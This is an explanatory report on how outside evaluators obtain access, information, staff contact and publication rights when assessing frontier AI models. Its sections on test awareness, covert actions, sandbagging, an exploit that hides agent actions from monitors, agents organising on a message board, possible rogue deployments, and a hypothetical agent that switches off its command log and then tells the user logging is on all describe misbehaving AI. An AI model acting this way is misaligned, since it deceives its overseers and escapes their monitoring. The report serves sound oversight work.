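METR acknowledged that it had not verified the statements. Such an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that an evaluator can cite, is weaker than evidence. A phrase like "no known evidence" also depends on who answers, because an employee can honestly say she knows of no contrary result when another team has one. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking which teams the developer consulted.

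Evaluators also need answers early enough to use them. METR sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, four days before it shared its draft. In a shorter test, the answers could easily have come too late to change anything.

Developers have since answered broader questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. They also answered a questionnaire, supplying non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. OpenAI updated its answers on the questionnaire's key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol.

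### Reviewing experiments from their records

Outside assessors used OpenAI's records to judge the company's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous. This review tested how far information can replace access to a model. METR (2025) received an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method. METR and the other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification.

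OpenAI limited the review to recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that measures whether a model can detect errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA score could determine whether OpenAI classified a model as highly capable.

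METR asked for further checks on that test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the earlier version had overestimated performance. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. METR also asked how often the model refused before and after the harmful training, since a refusal and a wrong answer can produce the same score.

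OpenAI reported that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

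METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, and its advice improved the experiment. It couldn't judge whether the final scores were too high, or rule out that OpenAI had chosen the thresholds after seeing the scores. Access to the model wouldn't have helped with this, because METR needed a short, dated document stating the thresholds.

### Three levels of access

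Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that evaluators and developers can describe an arrangement in the same terms. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, and each includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Dual-use topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Basic assurance, with obvious weaknesses found |
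| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Tool and data configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | Better estimates of what the model can do, and targeted tests of safeguards |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the filters themselves, with fine-tuning towards any objective | Contents of training data, harness architecture, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | The most accurate assessment, including hidden abilities and signs of sandbagging |

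Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. They think AL1 suits minor updates and low-risk models, while AL2 suits significant jumps in capability. They reserve AL3 for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further, can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. It matters especially for models that users can train themselves.

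Log-probabilities give the likelihood that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who drew a hundred samples would see about two such answers, give or take 1.4, but could get the 2% figure from log-probabilities with one query. Log-probabilities save far less work in a long agent run, where the outcome depends on thousands of tokens and on how the tools respond.

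Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and gradients show how changing the model's inputs or weights would affect its output. Evaluators can use them to find attacks or hidden behaviour that they would miss by only questioning the model. Most of the evidence for this comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

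The risks grow with the level of access. At AL1, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. At AL2, someone could analyse log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, or leak the data used to defeat its safeguards. With activations and gradients, an attacker might reconstruct some of the weights. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run only approved operations. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

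The levels are rough categories. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but they also give AL1 at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere describe as enough for both. Companies can also combine parts of different levels, but more of one kind of access doesn't fully replace another. Even an evaluator who has read all the training data may find it very hard to discover a hidden trigger in the model through queries, and an evaluator with one week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

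### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed official rules on evaluators' access to models and information. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company that follows it complies with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and access to models.

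The Code's drafters discussed dropping independent external evaluation but kept it mandatory, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A signatory may skip external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

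Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues explain, this can mean any of three standards:

- "best practice", the methods that model providers accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk
- "the state of the art", the forefront of research, governance and technology
- "more innovative" methods, which go further still

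They match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the mapping is their interpretation. They also warn that meeting either of the first two standards doesn't guarantee compliance. The first standard is partly circular, because if developers all give evaluators little access, they can call that accepted practice.

The Code lists information to give evaluators, as appropriate to the risk and the method, including the model specification (a document describing how the model should behave), system prompt, training data, test sets and past evaluation results. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. For monitoring after release, it requires access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their chains of thought.

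The safety and security chapter published by the European Commission (2025) also supports requests for details of the harness. Signatories recognise that they should assess a model together with the design of the surrounding system, the computing power it will have in use, and any "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can foresee these.

It is less clear whether outsiders are entitled to the same access as the developer's own staff. An appendix to the Code lists activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities) as part of adequate access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes this list as applying to in-house evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues apply the appendix to external ones. Apollo wants official guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access for external evaluators.

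### When models recognise tests

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A deceptive model that notices the test could behave well until its release. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark speculated in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

To find out whether thinking about being tested affects a model's behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

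Reading the chain of thought sometimes reveals that a model recognises a test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by telling it that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of the ability. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The transcripts therefore make the good score less reassuring.

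A model that recognises a test without writing this down is a harder problem. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed awareness in 0.8%. In later work, using another method of translating activations into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time. When it suppressed patterns related to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has a tool for suppressing test awareness, external evaluators should get an equivalent.

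Apollo's evidence is stronger for some of these requests than for others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning text, which ordinary customers cannot do, but it did not require access to activations. The case for activations rests mainly on Anthropic's studies, whose methods can also produce errors, so nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness. Apollo would also benefit from the access it recommends. Still, developers found these methods worth using, so it is hard to argue that outsiders have no use for them.

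Developers have serious reasons to give evaluators less information and access. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production, and provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it. Each additional person with access to activations or a list of known attacks could leak them. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and staff who set up and supervise special access have less time for other safety work. Many questions also don't require white-box access. For example, a helpful-only version in a strong harness will often be enough to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

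OpenAI and Apollo mainly disagree about who has to justify the level of access. By default, OpenAI grants deeper access only if the evaluation is shown to need it. Apollo wants external evaluators to get the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo's rule seems better for claims about deception and sandbagging, because outsiders can't easily show that they need a tool whose results they haven't seen. It is also less demanding for the developer than a general right to white-box access, since it covers only methods the developer has already used. For other claims, OpenAI's default is reasonable if the evaluator may publish which requests the company refused.

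### What to request

Before testing starts, an evaluator should ask the developer for:

- the exact name of each checkpoint, its differences from the version planned for release, and immediate notice of bugs or changes
- the released configuration and a version with as few safeguards as possible, with a list of the filters active on each
- the system prompt, tools and recommended harness, and any technique or tool that greatly improved performance internally
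- the budget at which the developer's own scores stopped rising, or a statement that they were still rising
- the raw chain of thought, and a written statement of whether any training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there
- the developer's results on the same risks, with methods and sample sizes, including any that conflict with its conclusions
- the thresholds that would change the developer's decision, and proof of when it set them
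- the dangerous topics in the training data, and whether the data contained the evaluator's tests or close variants of them
- known ways around the safeguards, and relevant incidents from internal use
- log-probabilities or fine-tuning, if the evaluator has to estimate rare answers or the most a model could do
- activations, the ability to edit the model's reasoning, and any method the developer used to reduce test awareness, if the question concerns deception or sandbagging
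- for each assurance that the evaluator can't check, the name of the person responsible and the teams that person consulted
- a written reason for every refusal, which the evaluator may mention in its report

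## Setting up communication between evaluators and staff

Evaluators can only request information that they know exists. They learn about much of the other relevant information by talking to the people who built the system, who can tell them what a label means, which records are incomplete and which rules nobody follows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how dangerous a model is often depends on how the company runs and supervises it, as well as on what the model can do. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The engineers on duty can tell evaluators what usually happens in these cases, which may differ from the written policy.

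### A name that looked like a project phase

METR and Redwood's investigators learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that "PHASEONE" was an agent and not a stage of a project. They had received the full copy of the message board about two weeks earlier.

The agents on the board named themselves. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, which was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task found the board and took the same name with a different number. It became the first agent's successor and began handing out work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

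If readers think PHASEONE is a project stage, a message about orders from PHASEONE looks like a reference to a schedule, and they miss the agent that organised much of the activity.

It's unclear whether a conversation would have corrected the mistake much sooner. OpenAI's own understanding of the incident was still changing, and the thousand or so new transcripts that arrived for the third visit may have resolved it. But asking takes very little time. Evaluators can keep a list of the names and abbreviations their conclusions depend on, with their current reading of each, and have staff check it every few days.

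Only staff could fill some other gaps. The transcripts couldn't show how OpenAI had selected them, so the investigators raised this in their first report, and OpenAI invited them back partly to clarify it. An OpenAI researcher also gave them the lead about training that had taught agents to collaborate.

### The channels and how closely to control them

An engagement needs at least six communication channels. For each one, the evaluators and the developer have to decide how closely the developer will supervise it and what to write down.

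| Channel | Purpose | For an open or informal channel | For a supervised or recorded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technical contact | Finding data, fixing accounts, knowing whom to ask | Evaluators who can also go straight to engineers get faster and fuller answers | Requests don't get lost, and engineers lose less time |
| Shared written channel | Questions, answers and notices of changes | An engineer who sees a wrong answer can correct it | A short list of members keeps test plans from the people under review |
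| Regular meetings | Model changes, late data, early findings | People mention doubts they wouldn't put in writing | Minutes settle later arguments about who promised what |
| Interviews with the system's builders | Learning how the system really works and what the documents omit | Staff speak more freely without a manager or a recorder in the room | The evaluator can cite the record, and the employee can prove what she said |
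| Route for urgent findings | Reaching someone who can stop a training run or close a security hole | A phone call is quickest | A written follow-up proves when the developer knew |
| Route for staff concerns | Hearing about problems that nobody put in the scope | Employees can speak without identifying themselves to management | The developer can protect secrets that have nothing to do with the evaluation |

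The technical contact does much of the daily work, and an engagement can stall if that person leaves. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after the investigators published their report. The two sides should name a deputy and keep requests where both the contact and the deputy can read them. It also helps if the contact can grant requests but only someone more senior can refuse them, in writing, so that a fairly junior employee doesn't have to choose between annoying the evaluators and annoying her boss.

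Meetings should be frequent enough that a misunderstanding can't waste much of the evaluators' time. That could mean every morning and evening on a two-day visit, or once a week over four months. Written interim reports can be more useful than meetings, because a vague answer to a written question is easier to spot. The Hugging Face investigators sent OpenAI a report after each of their first two visits, and each report led to another visit. But a developer that sees early findings has time to dispute them or patch a weakness before the evaluators have measured it. Evaluators testing safeguards may want to withhold details until a round of tests is over, unless the weakness is urgent.

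A mix of interviews with notes and informal conversations probably works best. In the interviews, evaluators write down anything they may want to cite, and the employee checks the notes for errors. Evaluators treat what they hear in informal conversations only as leads. These conversations are useful because people guess more freely when nobody is writing down their words, and an engineer's guess about where a problem lies can save days of searching. Managers should generally stay out of the room, since few people will explain in front of their manager that the team skips a required check. If the developer worries that employees will reveal unrelated secrets, it can brief them beforehand.

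Urgent findings have to reach someone with the authority to act. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a good route for disputes. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, first takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

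A dispute over redactions can wait a week, but evidence that a model is disabling its monitors during training can't. For findings like that, the agreement should name an executive who can pause the run, a substitute, and a deadline in hours for a reply. If the deadline passes, the evaluators should be free to go to the board. An executive can act faster than a board committee, but may also have more to lose from a delay. (Emergency contacts for tests that go wrong are a separate matter, which belongs in the rules of engagement.)

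### Apollo's terms for talking to OpenAI staff

Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI is a fairly strict example of how a developer can control communication between evaluators and staff. In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promises assessors "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", but the terms that Apollo published are narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with these employees and that formal conversations must go on record.

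Other employees may still approach the evaluators. Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

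Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors. The evaluator has to stop the conversation and inform OpenAI. If OpenAI lets them continue and the engineer gives details, Apollo still can't publish them on her word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, or look for the reward in the training records and report what it finds. If OpenAI refuses to attest and Apollo can't access the records, Apollo can report the refusal and the question it couldn't answer as a result.

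The attestation rule is useful because an engineer may know about only one part of a system or repeat a rumour, while a formal statement makes the company responsible for the answer. The rule also lets Apollo use a tip to decide where to search. Its value depends on whether OpenAI will attest to facts that embarrass it. A public refusal would look bad, which gives OpenAI a reason to attest, but if it refused, readers might learn only that some question stayed open. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Evaluators should ask for the same promise about attestations.

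*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the pilot. Without that right, the attestation rule would let a developer suppress anything evaluators learned only from staff.

The rule about other employees is harder to defend. It gives OpenAI a chance to stop a leak of unrelated secrets, but unless the evaluator is allowed to withhold the engineer's name, OpenAI also learns who came forward. An employee with a serious concern about her own managers may be the person Apollo most needs to hear from, but she would have good reason not to contact them.

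### Approved lists and Slack

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other.

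OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can use an existing process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances to outsiders, described the access as "deep" and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

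OpenAI's reply answers part of the criticism. A list of interviewees that evaluators can add to is much better than a closed one, but they can only ask for people whose names they know, and a developer that draws up the list may favour colleagues who are confident in the system. A developer could fix most of this by giving evaluators a directory of the teams involved and letting them choose some of the interviewees. It could still refuse a request if it gave a reason, which the evaluators could report.

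Evaluators and developers both have reasonable arguments about access to Slack. Apollo has to assess whether models attempted subversion during internal use, and staff may well mention strange behaviour to each other in chat long before anyone files an incident report. Interviews won't reliably recover these observations, because people forget. But a company's messages also contain legal advice, customer information, passwords and a lot of private conversation. If employees know that outsiders are reading everything, some will move their frankest discussions elsewhere, and the evaluators will see less than before. A sensible compromise is to give evaluators read-only access to the channels of the teams under review for the period in the scope, along with a list of any messages the developer removed and the reasons for removing them.

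By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. According to Infobae, neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

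Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. Transluce's terms would make such a dispute easier to judge, because Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Evaluators and staff in any engagement can do this by keeping a shared log that records the date of each request, the answer and the reason.

### The dismissals of October 2026

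Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside the company. On 8 October, all three gave their versions of events on X and published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI responded the next day.

OpenAI said it fired the three because a thorough investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement, which also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for that. It generally keeps individual employment matters private and gave no details of the violations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question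 the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that some of the alleged mishandling involved the evaluators.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and he called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents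 think.

Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and then couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

METR declined to comment to NPR. Without the details of the investigation, nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether the three broke the company's rules, or whether it would have treated less outspoken employees differently for the same conduct. The two accounts also don't conflict completely, since an employee could honestly believe that something he told METR was part of his job while the company honestly regarded it as a leak.

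The dismissals may affect future evaluations regardless of who is right. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. The claim is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with OpenAI, but the fear is plausible. Employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs partly over contact with evaluators, but don't know which rule those colleagues broke, will probably say less to evaluators than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule, without discussing anyone's case.

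The three addressed their letter to board members and three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety staff. They also wanted "well-defined internal procedures" for this work. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

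Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November. Korbak wasn't satisfied with those agreements, arguing that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get the same access as employees, and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

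### Which conversations the law protects

Whistleblower laws give employees less protection than they might expect when they report concerns to an external evaluator, because most of these laws cover reports to public authorities or to people inside the company, and an evaluator is usually neither.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial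 danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any job, but it covers reports of suspected violations of law, made to public bodies or to people with authority inside the company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees. It applies to reports made inside the organisation or to authorities and, under stricter conditions, to public disclosures.

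An engineer in California may have legal protection if she warns her manager or the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but probably not if she gives the same warning to METR. Whistleblower laws are even less likely to protect an employee who tells an evaluator that a test set is poor or that a monitor often breaks, because she isn't reporting a catastrophe or a crime. Many useful conversations are of this kind, and the only dependable protection for them is a written promise from the developer.

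### What to tell staff in writing

Staff need to know what they may discuss, with whom, who can answer a doubtful case, and what happens if they make a mistake. In its October statement OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which is a good principle, but employees can rely on it only if they know how the company applies it. A notice for a four-month engagement could read:

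> Six external evaluators are working in our offices from March to June. You may discuss the training run under review, its monitoring and any related incident with them, including confidential details. Don't share customer data, legal advice, passwords or model weights. If you are unsure about a subject, ask the assessment coordinator, who will reply in writing within one working day. You may rely on that reply. You don't need your manager's permission to speak to the evaluators. They will tell you before an interview whether they are taking notes, and will let you check anything they attribute to you. If you believe something dangerous is happening, you may tell them privately without asking anyone first, or write to the board's safety committee. Nothing in this notice or your contract limits your right to report to a public authority. If you share something by mistake, tell the coordinator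 as soon as you notice. We will not punish you for honest mistakes or for raising concerns. If we discipline you over contact with the evaluators, we will tell you in writing which rule you broke and what you did, and you may appeal to someone outside your management chain.

This is more permissive than OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo. A developer that insists on an approved list can name the people in the notice and explain how other employees can ask to join, but it should keep the private route for reporting dangers. The evaluators should read the notice before they sign the agreement and attach it to the scope of work, so that everyone works from the same rules.

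## Agreeing what stays confidential and what may be published

A confidentiality agreement usually covers whatever an evaluator reads, measures or hears from staff. Without one, the developer would share much less. But the agreement normally also gives the developer some control over the evaluator's report, and the two sides often disagree about how much. A developer has good reason to keep secret a method of breaking its filter, but a clause that allows this may also let it hide the fact that the filter can be broken.

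### The clauses OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who test models before release. The evaluator is called "Supplier" in some places and "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in others, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract, and a particular evaluator may not have agreed to every excerpted term.

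Confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research while doing the work, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The clause on research publications adds unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. If an evaluator finds that an unreleased model lies to users, the transcript and the fact that the model lies are OpenAI's confidential information.

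A model counts as unreleased if the general public can't use that version or snapshot on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. A launch therefore lifts the restriction on some results, but only those from the version OpenAI launches. An early checkpoint or a helpful-only model may never be released, and its outputs would then stay confidential. Under these clauses, METR would still need permission to publish results from the first of its two GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoints.

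The terms are confidential too, so an evaluator can't freely tell readers that OpenAI had to approve her report. OpenAI loosened this restriction when it published the excerpts, because the contract exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator.

OpenAI lets evaluators use their work for research, teaching and academic papers if the use is non-commercial and discloses nothing confidential without prior written permission. OpenAI must also review and approve the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure". The published clauses set no deadline for OpenAI's response, list no grounds for refusal, and give the evaluator no right to announce a refusal.

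OpenAI describes its practice more mildly, saying that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy and tries to make publication possible. It cites three reports, by METR, Apollo and Irregular, that were published after such a review. So OpenAI does approve some reports, but outsiders can't tell how often it refuses, because evaluators bound by these terms couldn't disclose a refusal.

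The exceptions cover information that was already public, that the evaluator already had, that she lawfully received from someone else, or that colleagues with no access to OpenAI's secrets developed independently. She has to be able to prove that an exception applies, so it is worth depositing a dated copy of every test before the engagement starts. Results from a generally available version of a model are also exempt when they appear in non-commercial research.

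If a law or court order requires disclosure, the evaluator may comply, but she must try to limit what she hands over, seek confidential treatment for it, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception seems to cover only compelled disclosure, so an evaluator who wanted to warn a regulator on her own initiative would have to rely on whistleblower law, which protects only some people and some kinds of report.

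Each piece of information stays confidential for two years after it is disclosed. Trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it) stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time for a finding about an AI model, since the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. It is also unclear when the two years begin for something the evaluator discovered herself, because OpenAI never disclosed it to her.

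### What an evaluator could say about a bad result

Suppose a developer uses these clauses, and an evaluator runs its unreleased coding agent 300 times. In 12 runs, or 4%, the agent switches off the command log that the developer relies on to supervise its agents, then tells the user that logging is on. The developer thanks the evaluator, disputes the importance of the finding, and a month later releases a slightly newer checkpoint with a note that outside experts tested the model.

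| What the evaluator wants to do | Position under the clauses |
|---|---|
| Publish the 4% figure and two transcripts before the launch | She needs written approval |
| Tell a journalist that she has concerns, without details | She probably needs approval, because the concerns come from an unreleased model |
| Announce that the developer blocked her report | She probably can't without permission |
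| Publish the test itself | She can if she can prove that she had it before the engagement |
| Publish the 4% figure after the launch | She still needs approval, because the public has a different checkpoint |
| Repeat the test on the released model and publish the new result | She probably can, if she uses nothing confidential |
| Give the finding to a court that orders it | She can, but the developer may take part in the proceeding |
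| Publish everything after two years | She probably can, apart from trade secrets |

A full contract could change some of these answers. On this reading, her best option is to repeat the test on the released model. If the rate is still 4%, about 75 runs, which are cheap, give her a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But the released version may have extra filters or hide its chain of thought, and customers will already be using it. If the developer keeps a model for internal use only, she has no public version to test. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also kept for internal use.

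The developer could also approve a softer report. It might accept a sentence that the agent "occasionally exceeded its instructions" and remove both the rate and the false statement about logging. The published clauses don't require the developer to show readers that it cut anything.

### Four sets of publication terms

Four engagements of 2026 used more specific terms. They differ a good deal in what readers can find out about omissions.

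| Engagement | Public version | What the developer could withhold | Limits on the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | One report on four companies, based partly on private reports to each | Non-public evidence that the company had not approved | No editorial control |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Sensitive information | Evaluators could not disclose redactions independently |
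| Hugging Face investigation, August | A detailed report with no more than thirty raw chain-of-thought excerpts | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | A statement on the first page about important redactions |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, agreed in November | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and a right to explain the effect of redactions |

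For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate the agreements. The companies' control over the evidence evidently left METR free to publish uncomfortable conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though METR thought they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and that an attacker could disable or fool them.

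But the process had drawbacks that aren't visible in the result, which Cotra, who ran the project, describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was connected to misalignment risk. It therefore asked narrow questions, such as whether a company's models could reason in something other than ordinary language, and was unlikely to discover problems it hadn't thought of. It couldn't ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them.

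For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to a wider range of peers, and many new considerations came up. Confidentiality had kept these out of the analysis when they would have been most useful. Evaluators could reduce this problem by having two or three outside specialists sign the same agreement at the start and criticise the unredacted draft.

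The public summary of the monitoring test contained bad news too. CNA reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The evaluators told readers that they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* adds that they never intended the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public. This arrangement is reasonable if the purpose is to help OpenAI repair its monitor, since OpenAI got all 61 pages, but it does much less to reassure outsiders.

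Even so, the ban on independently disclosing redactions is hard to justify. Attackers would gain very little from knowing that OpenAI had removed three passages for security reasons, but readers would learn that the summary was incomplete. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### How redactions worked in the Hugging Face report

Wijk and colleagues had a useful protection against OpenAI's broad right to redact. They and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. Readers could learn from a summary statement on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. According to the published statement, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted.

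This statement gives a developer a reason to compromise, because the first page carries a warning if the developer refuses to let the evaluators describe an important redaction. It also reveals no secrets. However, it covers only what the evaluators consider important to their conclusions. The developer could redact a fact that bears on a question outside the evaluation's scope, and the statement would not change.

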